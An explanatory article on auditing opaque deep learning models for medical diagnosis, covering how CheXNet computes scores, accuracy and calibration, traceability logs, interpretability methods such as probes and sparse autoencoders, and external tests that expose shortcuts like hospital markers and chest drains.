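# Auditing and monitoring opaque deep learning models for medical diagnosis

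## What is a black-box diagnostic model, and what would it mean to trace its output?

A black-box diagnostic model is a computer program that takes patient data, such as an X-ray, tissue slide or health record, and outputs a diagnosis or its probability, without a readable account of why the patient got that result. Users can see only its input and output. Many of these models are deep neural networks, which pass the data through many layers of arithmetic using millions of numbers set by automatic training. Even the designers of a deep network cannot scrutinise the reasoning behind a given output. Yet Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) note in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that regulators have approved medical AI systems at a fast-rising rate over roughly the past decade.

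This makes such a model hard to check. An audit is a structured check, by someone other than the builder, of whether a model does what its makers claim. An auditor can measure how often the model is right and ask for records of how its makers built it and how a hospital used it, but this information may not explain why a particular patient got a particular diagnosis. People use the word "traceability" both for having such records and for being able to explain a diagnosis, which hides the difference.

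### From an X-ray to a score

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a pneumonia detector of the same name. The model is old for the field, but its method is public and simple enough to follow from start to finish.

The X-ray arrives as a grid of brightness values. Software shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels, 50,176 in all, and rescales the values. The first layer of the network then slides small grids of numbers, the weights, across the image. At each position it multiplies every brightness value by the weight lying over it and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, a feature map, which might have high values wherever a dark area borders a light one. The program sets negative values to zero, and the next layer treats the new maps as the first layer treated the image. CheXNet has 121 layers. By the end the X-ray has turned into 1,024 coarse maps. The program averages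 each of these into a single number, *a*, and the last layer adds them up with one more set of weights:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄a₁₀₂₄ + b

A final formula, the sigmoid, squeezes this sum into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If z comes to 0.4, the score p is 0.60.

To turn a model's score into a diagnosis, somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to pick a threshold above which the software reports a finding. This choice affects how much follow-up testing is needed. *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening for tuberculosis* cites a study of the screening program qXR in rural Nigeria, where a threshold of 0.5 meant 435 follow-up laboratory tests and a threshold of 0.3 meant 738.

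Nobody sets the weights by hand. CheXNet started with weights from a network that had learned to sort everyday photographs, and training then adjusted them, about seven million in all, on 98,637 chest X-rays. Each X-ray carried a label, y, equal to 1 if an automatic search of the radiology report had turned up pneumonia and 0 if it had not. The program took 16 images at a time, computed their scores, and measured the error with a loss function:

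L = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

For an image labelled as pneumonia, only the first term counts, and it shrinks towards zero as the score nears 1. For any other image, only the second term counts, and it shrinks towards zero as the score nears 0. The factors w₊ and w₋ compensate for the rarity of pneumonia. w₊ is the share of negative images in the training set, and w₋ is the share of positive ones. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each of the seven million weights would lower the loss, and moves each weight a little that way. One pass through the training images takes about 6,200 of these steps. Rajpurkar and his colleagues kept the version with the lowest loss on a separate set of images. Nothing in the procedure favours weights that represent something a radiologist would recognise, which is one reason the finished weights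 are so hard to interpret.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Suppose a hospital tests a different, imaginary model on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia according to the ground truth. The ground truth is the diagnosis everyone agrees to treat as correct for scoring. The threshold is 0.15.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.15 or more | 80 | 180 |
| Score below 0.15 | 20 | 720 |

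Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, here 720 of 900, which is also 80%. Only 80 of the 260 flagged patients (31%) have pneumonia, because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones. A threshold of 0.03 might catch 95 of the 100 sick patients but also flag 405 healthy ones. Real models show the same tradeoff. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, a commercial program found 76% of collapsed lungs among hospital inpatients at the developer's threshold of 0.208 and 96% at a threshold of 0.079, although the difference was not statistically significant because the test set held so few cases.

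AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The 1,000 patients make 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and if the sick patient has the higher score in 78,300 of them, the AUROC is 0.87. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. CheXNet reached 0.768 for pneumonia.

Calibration is agreement between the scores and the observed frequencies. If 50 of the 1,000 patients score about 0.3, about 15 of them should have pneumonia. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the scores rank patients. Halving every score would leave the ranking, and so the AUROC of 0.87, unchanged, but 30% of the patients who then score about 0.15 would have pneumonia.

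CheXNet's scores can differ greatly from probabilities. Its loss function gives extra weight to the rare positive images, so if the network fits that loss perfectly, a patient whose real risk equals the training-set average gets a score of 0.5. If one image in a hundred carries the pneumonia label, the score of 0.60 in the example above would correspond to a real risk of about 1.5%. A doctor who read it as "60% likely" would overestimate the risk by a factor of about forty. This discrepancy can be found from the loss function or by counting outcomes, without inspecting the network's layers.

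### Secrecy, skill and scale

The sociologist Jenna Burrell argued in 2016 that people call algorithms opaque for three different reasons, and Hatherley and colleagues apply the same distinction to medicine. A company may keep the workings secret. The people affected may lack the training to understand them. Or the model may be too large and complex for anyone to understand, even with full access and any amount of training.

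The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* examines a chest X-ray program in routine hospital use that gives each finding a score from 1 to 100 and reports those above 50. The researchers did not have access to scores of 50 and below, so they could not compute the AUROC or the calibration. The manufacturer could end this kind of opacity, which has nothing to do with neural networks, by releasing the scores. If a model is opaque to a doctor who is unfamiliar with code, the remedy is to teach the doctor or hire an expert. CheXNet's design, loss function and data are already public. Its remaining opacity is due to its scale, and disclosure does not reduce it.

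This third kind of opacity can obscure both how the training data led to a model's weights and why the finished model gives a particular output for a particular image. Hatherley and colleagues call the first training opacity and the second inference opacity. They attribute training opacity to the procedure's sensitivity to tiny changes in the data, even in their order, and inference opacity to the number of weights, which is too large for any person to hold in memory.

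The order in which a model sees its training images can greatly change its predictions for individual patients. In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) trained CheXNet 50 times on the same images with the same settings, changing only the order of the images. The AUROC for pneumonia differed by at most 0.023 among nearly all the copies, but one X-ray ranked at the 48th percentile of pneumonia risk in one copy and at the 95th in another. Across all X-rays and findings, the average gap between a patient's highest and lowest rank was 43 percentile points. Averaging the scores of ten copies removed nearly 70% of the variability.

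Newer networks still have this problem. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. In the main experiments, only two of 1,000 models differed significantly in accuracy from the best model in their group. Yet the share of images on which a group's models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Larger networks gave more consistent predictions where they were also more accurate, but otherwise size made little difference.

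The random seed, the number that starts the computer's shuffling during training, may be part of why a patient got a particular result. A developer can record the seed and use it to repeat the training, but no doctor would accept it as a reason for the result.

### Two meanings of traceability

Feng, Harte and colleagues (2024) complain in *The risks of artificial intelligence* that the "traceability of the decision-making process is very limited" in AI systems, by which they mean that nobody can find out the reasoning behind a conclusion. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same word for the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and human decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. A hospital could be able to reconstruct all of this and still have no way to find out the reasoning behind a diagnosis. Technical standards don't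 settle which meaning to use. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes two definitions from software engineering, one about relationships between items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it, and another about how far each element "establishes its reason for existing".

Medicine also has an older, stricter sense of traceability, which Li and Plebani (2026) discuss alongside the new one in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*. Metrological traceability is a property of a measurement result, such as a blood glucose value. The laboratory's analyser is calibrated with a calibrator, whose value comes from the manufacturer's own procedure. The chain of calibrations continues unbroken up to a recognised reference, with a stated uncertainty at every link. This chain makes results from two laboratories comparable.

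Li and Plebani define algorithmic traceability as the capacity to reconstruct, audit and reproduce the path by which a system generates an output. That path includes where the data and labels came from, how the developers transformed them, which code and model version ran, and what changed later. They call the record an "audit trail for computation" and warn against mistaking it for a chain of calibrations. Even a carefully assembled training set is not a certified reference material, and expert consensus is not automatically a higher-order standard. CheXNet's labels, for example, can be traced back only to a text search of radiology reports. A perfect record of the path would guarantee that the same image gives the same score again, but not that the score is correct or comparable with one from another company's model.

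Even the reconstruction takes some care. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes the transparency of an algorithm, of the code that implements it, and of a particular run on particular hardware and data. CheXNet's published description covers the algorithm, and Zech and his colleagues worked from an open-source version of the code. Neither would reveal the order of the images in the original training run, which could only come from a record of that run.

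### What a complete log leaves open

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with a cough. The imaginary model gives her X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.11, below the threshold of 0.15, and the doctor sends her home. Two days later she returns with severe pneumonia, and a radiologist who re-examines the first X-ray points to a faint shadow behind the heart.

At most hospitals the investigation would stall early, because medicine has no widely adopted standard for recording each use of an AI model. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose one, MedLog, with nine fields for every use: header, model, user, target, inputs, artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. With all nine filled in, an investigator could check the target and input fields to see whether the software had processed this woman's image or somebody else's. The header would give the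 time of the analysis, and the user field would identify who or what had requested it. The model field would name the exact version, so an engineer could load the stored weights, run the image again and see whether the score was still 0.11. Version records might show that the hospital had raised the threshold from 0.10 to 0.15 the month before, which would fully explain why no alert appeared. Li and Plebani stress that thresholds, preprocessing code and data interfaces shape what the user sees as much as the trained model does.

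The log would not explain the 0.11. The shadow may have had no effect on the score. It may have raised the score while another feature, such as a mark typical of a scanner used for healthier patients, lowered it again. Or similar shadows may have been common among training images whose reports never mentioned pneumonia. These explanations have very different implications for the next patient, but the log is consistent with all of them, since the rerun gives 0.11 in every case. Storing the output of each of the 121 layers would not show which explanation is correct. MedLog's optional artifacts field can hold heat maps and written reasoning, but whether these accurately describe the computation depends on the method that produced them. The doctor still faces what Hatherley and colleagues describe as the reconciliation problem, which is that someone who cannot follow a model's reasoning has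 no rational way to settle a disagreement with it.

Logs can still provide some evidence about a model's reasons. An engineer who can rerun the model can also run it on an altered image, with the shadow or the scanner mark painted out, and see whether the score changes. Many records together can also reveal a pattern that no single record contains. At the University Hospital of Bern, Noori and colleagues logged an intensive-care warning model over 212 patient admissions. As the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, the predicted risk fell, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The same records confirmed an earlier staff complaint about alarms straight after admission, showing that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. The hospital needed only a count of time-stamped alarms to decide to stop passing those early alerts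 on to physicians.

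## Why do a network's weights not show its reasons, and how much can be recovered?

The weights of a network fully determine every score it gives, but they do not show which features of an image a particular score depended on. The problem already appears in a network with six weights. Suppose its input is two numbers for each X-ray: x₁, the strength of an opacity in the lung (a pale patch that can be a sign of pneumonia), and x₂, the strength of a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner. Between input and output it computes two hidden values, h₁ and h₂:

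h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ + h₂

ReLU is the name of CheXNet's step of setting negative values to zero. Here are two patients, each with the mark and then with the mark removed from the image:

| | Opacity x₁ | Mark x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Patient A, mark removed | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Patient B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
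| Patient B, mark removed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The mark does not change patient A's score, because it raises h₁ by 1 and lowers h₂ by 1, and the two changes cancel when h₁ and h₂ are added. For patient B, the mark doubles the score. The sum inside h₂ is −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so h₂ cannot fall far enough to offset the rise in h₁.

Every weight in this network is visible, and the weights are the same for both patients. Five are 1 and the sixth is −1. No single weight shows that the mark affects the score only when it is stronger than the opacity. To find that rule, someone has to work out which hidden units are on (above zero) for which patients. The score is 2x₁ when the mark is no stronger than the opacity, and x₁ + x₂ when it is stronger.

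This takes a minute with two units. But each unit can be on or off, so every added unit doubles the number of possible combinations, and each combination can have its own formula. Three hundred units allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most would never occur on real X-rays, but CheXNet has far more than three hundred units, and nobody can go through even the combinations that do occur.

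An engineer can still take a single X-ray, record which units are on, and write out the exact formula that applied to it. For a real image, this formula is a weighted sum of tens of thousands of pixel values, and it stops being valid as soon as a change to the image switches a unit on or off. For example, the formula for patient B is x₁ + x₂. If it stayed valid, removing the mark would lower the score from 4 to 1, but the score falls only to 2 because h₂ switches on.

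### One concept, many units

h₁ is 4 for both patients, so it takes both units to distinguish a strong opacity with a faint mark from a faint opacity with a strong mark. Researchers call this a distributed representation, in which the network encodes a concept as a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for several concepts.

In Inception v1, a network that classifies everyday photographs, a single neuron (or unit) responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons will encode unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. On this view, an auditor who examined each neuron in a diagnostic network would find few that represented only an opacity or only a scanner mark.

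Comparing two networks' weights doesn't help much either, because different weights can compute the same thing. In the toy network, doubling both weights leading into h₁ and halving the one leading out of it leaves every patient's score unchanged.

### Equal test scores from different features

Networks that depend on different features can also get the same test results. If the mark is exactly as strong as the opacity in every training image, the formulas 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ give identical scores on all the training images and on any test images from the same source. At another hospital, a patient with an opacity of 3 and no mark would score 6, 0 or 3, depending on which formula training produced.

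D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source. They distinguish this from problems in the data themselves, as in a skin-cancer dataset where doctors had drawn ink around lesions they thought were cancerous. The most accurate possible model for that dataset has to use the ink, because it reflects a doctor's judgment that may not be recoverable from the skin. When the training procedure is underspecified, a model that ignored the misleading feature would do just as well on the test, but the developer couldn't identify that model from the test results.

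D'Amour and colleagues repeated the last stage of training a model for diabetic eye disease ten times, changing only the random starting values. The training images came from four types of camera. The ten copies' AUROCs differed more on 287 images from a fifth type than on the standard test set of 3,712 images, and by more than the smaller sample would easily explain (p = 0.007). Two copies with nearly identical calibration on each of the four original camera types had clearly different calibration on the new one. A similar experiment with a skin model gave weaker evidence. The copies' accuracy varied by skin type, but the variation was hard to attribute to chance for only one type (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

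The fifty copies of CheXNet that Zech and his colleagues trained gave different predictions for individual patients, even on familiar kinds of image. The retinal experiment shows that a hospital with new equipment may also get a better or worse model by luck. Neither experiment identifies the features that any copy depended on. To identify them, researchers have to examine the hidden values or change the input.

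### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's hidden values to test what information those values contain. The probe turns the hidden values into a probability in the same way as CheXNet's last layer, and training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the network's. If the probe can separate images with a chest drain from images without one, the hidden values contain information about chest drains.

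Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, used probes on MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports. They attached a probe to each of the 16 blocks in the part of MedCLIP that processes images, and another to its final output. They trained the probes on 69,625 X-rays to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. Several earlier studies had found that the drain can act as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

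The researchers split the test images into four groups, by whether the patient had pneumothorax and whether there was a drain, and plotted each probe's confidence, the distance of its score from 0.5. They did not train any probe to find drains. All four curves stayed low until block 13 and then separated. The two groups with pneumothorax rose to between 0.35 and 0.41, with or without a drain, while the two healthy groups stayed below 0.25. So the main split at block 13 was between sick and healthy patients. Among healthy patients, the curve was lower for those without a drain, and this smaller difference is the sign of a shortcut.

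Pedersen and colleagues interpret this as a drain shortcut emerging in the later layers. Their interpretation fits an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which small artificial squares added to images affected a network's later layers and noise spread across the image affected its earlier ones. But confidence measures only a score's distance from 0.5, so higher confidence for healthy patients with drains does not by itself show that the drain pushed their scores towards pneumothorax. The final probe was also only slightly better at ranking patients with drains (AUROC 0.840) than those without (0.812).

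Label errors further weaken the conclusion. People had marked the drains in the images with pneumothorax, but another neural network had marked them in the healthy images. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found drains in three that were labelled as having none. The difference between the two healthy groups depends on these labels. Missed drains in the no-drain group would tend to shrink a real difference, while wrongly detected drains in the other group could distort it in ways that are hard to predict. Five images are too few to estimate how common either error is. In a second dataset, the researchers also found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

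Even with perfect labels, a probe shows only that information is present. In the toy network, (h₁ − h₂) / 2 equals the strength of the mark whenever both units are on. For patient A it gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, which is correct, although the mark had no effect on that patient's score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, points out that later layers may never use what a probe finds. Pedersen and colleagues' probes also used new weights to turn MedCLIP's hidden values into pneumothorax scores, so any dependence on drains may have arisen when the researchers trained the probes.

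In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a network to count black shapes on a grid and tested whether the hidden values that reveal the count also determine the network's answer. Using a technique called activation patching, they copied hidden values from an image with two shapes into the network while it processed an image with one, and checked whether the answer changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes could read the number of shapes from the hidden values at a shape's position with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those values did not change the answer. The reverse was true in the middle layers, where probes read the number poorly but replacing the values changed the answer, so an auditor who relied on probes alone would have looked in the wrong layers. The images were far simpler than an X-ray, but that also meant the researchers knew exactly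 what the network was supposed to compute.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only look for something the researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a way to search without a list. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the hidden values as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, and researchers then try to name the features. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, give the standard form. If h is the list of hidden values, the autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths z, and from them a reconstruction ĥ:

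z = ReLU(W₁(h − c) + b)

ĥ = W₂z + c

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c to make this loss small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of all feature strengths)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder keeps most of them at zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

A dictionary of two features would be enough for the toy network. An image with an opacity and no mark always gives equal hidden values, such as (3, 3), so one feature could be (1, 1). An image with a mark and no opacity gives hidden values such as (3, 0), so the other could be (1, 0). The natural names for these features would be "opacity" and "mark". Patient A's hidden values, (4, 2), are then 2 × opacity + 2 × mark.

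Renzulli and colleagues applied the method to MedCLIP, rewriting the 512 hidden values of its last layer with a dictionary of 8,192 features. About 30% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active. To name the others, they showed MedGemma, a medical AI model, the X-rays that activated each feature most strongly and asked what the images had in common. They tested each name by having MedGemma use it to pick out the activating images from a set in which half were activating, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. MedGemma reached at least 70% for 21 distinct descriptions of features, compared with two in the same test on MedCLIP's raw hidden values.

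The improvement was small by another measure. The researchers calculated how evenly each feature's correlations were spread over 14 diagnostic labels. A feature related equally to all 14 would score 3.81 bits, and one related to a single label would score 0. The average fell from 2.38 bits for the raw values to 2.25 for the autoencoder's features. For example, one feature stood for severe right-sided pneumothorax together with "multiple lines/tubes in place". This combines the disease with its treatment, which an auditor would need to separate to find out whether a model relies on drains.

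Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They used 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans at ten institutions, and two networks, BiomedParse, which was trained on medical images, and the general-purpose DINOv3. A classifier using all 1,536 of BiomedParse's hidden values recognised anatomy with an AUROC of 0.907. With only the ten most useful features from the sparse autoencoder, it kept 87.8% of that figure, or about 0.80. That percentage overstates the result because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is already 55% of the full network's score. The ten features kept about 73% of the full network's improvement over guessing, which is still a lot for so few features.

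The study's most useful control was a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) explain that such a comparison matters because probes and sparse autoencoders can yield plausible explanations of networks that have never learned anything. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to human emotions, because they hadn't corrected for the number of statistical tests. In Wesp and colleagues' test, the autoencoders in some settings reconstructed the random network's hidden values about as well as those of the trained networks, so a good reconstruction is no evidence that the features mean anything. But the random network's features reached an AUROC of only 0.606 to 0.651, and the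 trained networks' features therefore reflect something those networks learned.

The evidence for the features' names is weaker. One copy of MedGemma described each of the 100 purest features, and a second copy had to pick that description out of five. It succeeded for 70 of BiomedParse's features and 83 of DINOv3's, where guessing would have given 20. No radiologist checked the names, and two copies of one model are likely to share mistakes. When a search for abdominal CT images of an elderly patient used BiomedParse's named features, it returned chest images, because the dictionary had no feature specific to abdominal CT.

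More importantly for diagnosis, the dataset contained no pathological cases. The features describe the type of scan, the viewing angle, the part of the body and the patient's age or sex. The study therefore could not test whether sparse autoencoders would separate a tumour from a harmless cyst as cleanly as they separate a CT scan from an MRI scan.

### The case for single neurons

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questioned whether networks need this kind of unpacking. He had helped discover the circuit that became the standard example of superposition, and now believes that he and his colleagues misread it. When he retrained Inception v1 at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary improvements to its design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. From early checks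 of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

Two studies from November 2026 support the idea. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied in another language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a second model could use these to predict whether a neuron would fire on a given passage. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a language model's output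 and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. It also found that many neurons contribute to a single fact, but most of them have a recognisable connection to it.

If these results carry over to diagnostic networks, auditors could study the network directly and avoid the dictionary's dead features and imperfect reconstruction. The evidence so far comes from language models and a network for everyday photographs. A network with readable neurons may also use too many of them to audit. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 language models. To stay within the same 2.9%, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each word or word fragment, and the largest needed about 286,000.

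The toy network has the same difficulty on a small scale. Neuron h₁ is fully described as the opacity plus the mark, and h₂ as the amount by which the opacity exceeds the mark. But these descriptions explain patient B's score only when someone combines them with that patient's values. That is easy for two neurons, but nobody has a method for turning the descriptions of a quarter of a million neurons into a reason that a doctor could check. A complete account of networks' mechanisms was long the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team's priorities have shifted towards work with a more immediate use in AI safety.

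### From a named feature to one patient's diagnosis

Even with a good dictionary, an auditor who finds that a feature named "scanner mark" was active for a patient cannot conclude that the mark influenced the diagnosis. In the toy network, the mark did not change patient A's score, although all the obvious checks suggest that it did. The mark feature has a strength of 2 and supplies 2 of the 6 points in the score in the last layer. Deleting it from the hidden values, which turns (4, 2) into (2, 2), lowers the score to 4. But deleting the mark from the X-ray leaves the score at 6, because the opacity feature rises from 2 to 3 and makes up the difference. The feature's name was accurate and the calculation of its contribution was exact, but they described how the network had divided up the score internally, not what the score would have been without the mark.

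In larger networks, features that help a probe read information can also matter little to the network's own output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe that reads from a language model's hidden values whether a statement is true. Deleting 16 features that mattered a lot to the probe but little to the model changed the model's true-or-false answer in 6% of cases, compared with 1% for 16 random features. Deleting 16 features that mattered to both changed the answer in 13% of cases, and deleting a larger set of 54 changed it in 27%.

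Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied attention heads, the components that set how much weight a network gives to each patch of an image. In a network trained on everyday photographs, they found one head that focused on the text in the corner of 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted over the text, the head gave more weight to the lungs. But when they disabled the same head in a version of the network trained to diagnose chest X-rays, only 5% of the diagnoses changed, and they changed about as often in images where the head did not focus on the text. Disabling three such heads changed 10% of the diagnoses, and again the changes were not concentrated in images where the heads focused on the text.

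Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information and take over when heads are disabled. That is possible, but one would expect the same result if the corner text did not affect the diagnosis. A more direct test would be to paint over the text and record whether the diagnosis changes.

Named features have been a better guide to what a model relies on across a whole dataset. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a biased pneumothorax classifier on 576 sick patients who all had a drain and 576 healthy patients who had none. On test images, it was right for only 33.3% of patients in the group where it did worst, compared with 56.0% when trained on balanced data. The researchers then had a language model search the features of a sparse autoencoder for anything that was not itself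 evidence of a collapsed lung, and it picked out features for drains, heart-monitor leads and text printed on the image. Retraining on the biased images, with a penalty whenever these features affected the score, matched the balanced result and in some versions exceeded it.

Since blocking the features repaired much of the damage, the biased classifier must have depended on something they captured. Each test group contained only 25 patients, so one patient shifts a group's result by four percentage points, and even the balanced classifier was barely better than chance in its worst group. The result also describes groups, so it does not establish that a drain determined any particular patient's classification.

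Suppose a feature named after a shadow behind the heart was active when the imaginary model missed the woman's pneumonia. The network then probably registered the shadow, but her score of 0.11 might have been the same without it. To find out, an engineer would have to rerun the model on an altered image. This is harder on a real X-ray than setting x₂ to zero, because a crude patch of grey can itself affect the score. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes an image generator that redraws an X-ray with one property altered, such as the direction from which the technician took it. If the diagnosis changes along with a property that should be irrelevant, the model depends on a shortcut, and the auditor can discover this even when every available test image contains the same bias. The method assumes that no unrecorded factor influences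 both the altered property and the rest of the image, which the researchers admit is probably false for real data. It can also alter only recorded properties, so it can't test the effect of a scanner mark that nobody has noticed.

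## What errors hide behind a good test score, and how do auditors find them?

Most developers test a diagnostic model on images set aside from the same collection as the training images. A shortcut that worked in training will usually work in that test too, so the score can be high for the wrong reason. The score is also an average, so a model can do badly on a small group of patients without lowering it much. Auditors have found both problems without reading any hidden values, mainly by testing models on other patients and sorting through the models' mistakes.

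### Pneumonia networks at an unfamiliar hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks that detect pneumonia on X-rays still work at hospitals that supplied none of their training images. No earlier study had checked this. They used CheXNet's design and 158,323 X-rays from three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. The pneumonia label appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

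The method is called external testing. The auditor freezes the model, collects images from a hospital that contributed nothing to its training, establishes the ground truth there, and compares the score with the developer's own. Here are the AUROCs:

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
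| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on NIH images and the one trained on Mount Sinai images each did significantly worse on the other's images. The network trained on both sources had the best score of all, 0.931 on a combined test set, but it scored much lower on images from Indiana. Oddly, it also scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two halves of the combined set.

The reason is that AUROC compares patients in pairs, one sick and one healthy. At the rates above, about 73% of the pairs in the combined set match a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked patients only by hospital would get all of these right. It would do no better than chance on the 25% of pairs in which both patients come from the same hospital, and its AUROC would be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a program and it scored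 0.861, higher than any of their networks scored within a single hospital.

A network can use this shortcut only if it can tell the hospitals apart. The researchers trained a network to identify the source of each image, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left or right were especially informative. Cropping out the markers would not have helped much, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

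Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia networks use an image's hospital of origin as a cue by building training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. Each set had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, with pneumonia in 5% overall. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the internal AUROC rose to 0.899, but the Indiana AUROC was 0.641. A developer who looked only at internal scores would have preferred the second network. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the drop there from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be due to chance.

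Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the danger. Another network distinguished X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 portable X-rays. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the reversal only when they went back and looked at the images.

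### Shortcuts that survive an external test

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited a type of model that many groups published early in the pandemic. These groups took their COVID-19 images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources, such as the style of the left-right marker, perfectly separated sick from healthy.

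DeGrave and his colleagues rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, gathered from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They also assembled a second dataset, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images all from the Valencia region of Spain, and expected it to contain fewer shortcuts. Then they trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. DeGrave's later *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024) gives AUROCs above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, and of 0.76 and 0.70 on the other one. The networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Training on the Spanish images did not prevent this drop, and all ten network designs that DeGrave tried had the same problem.

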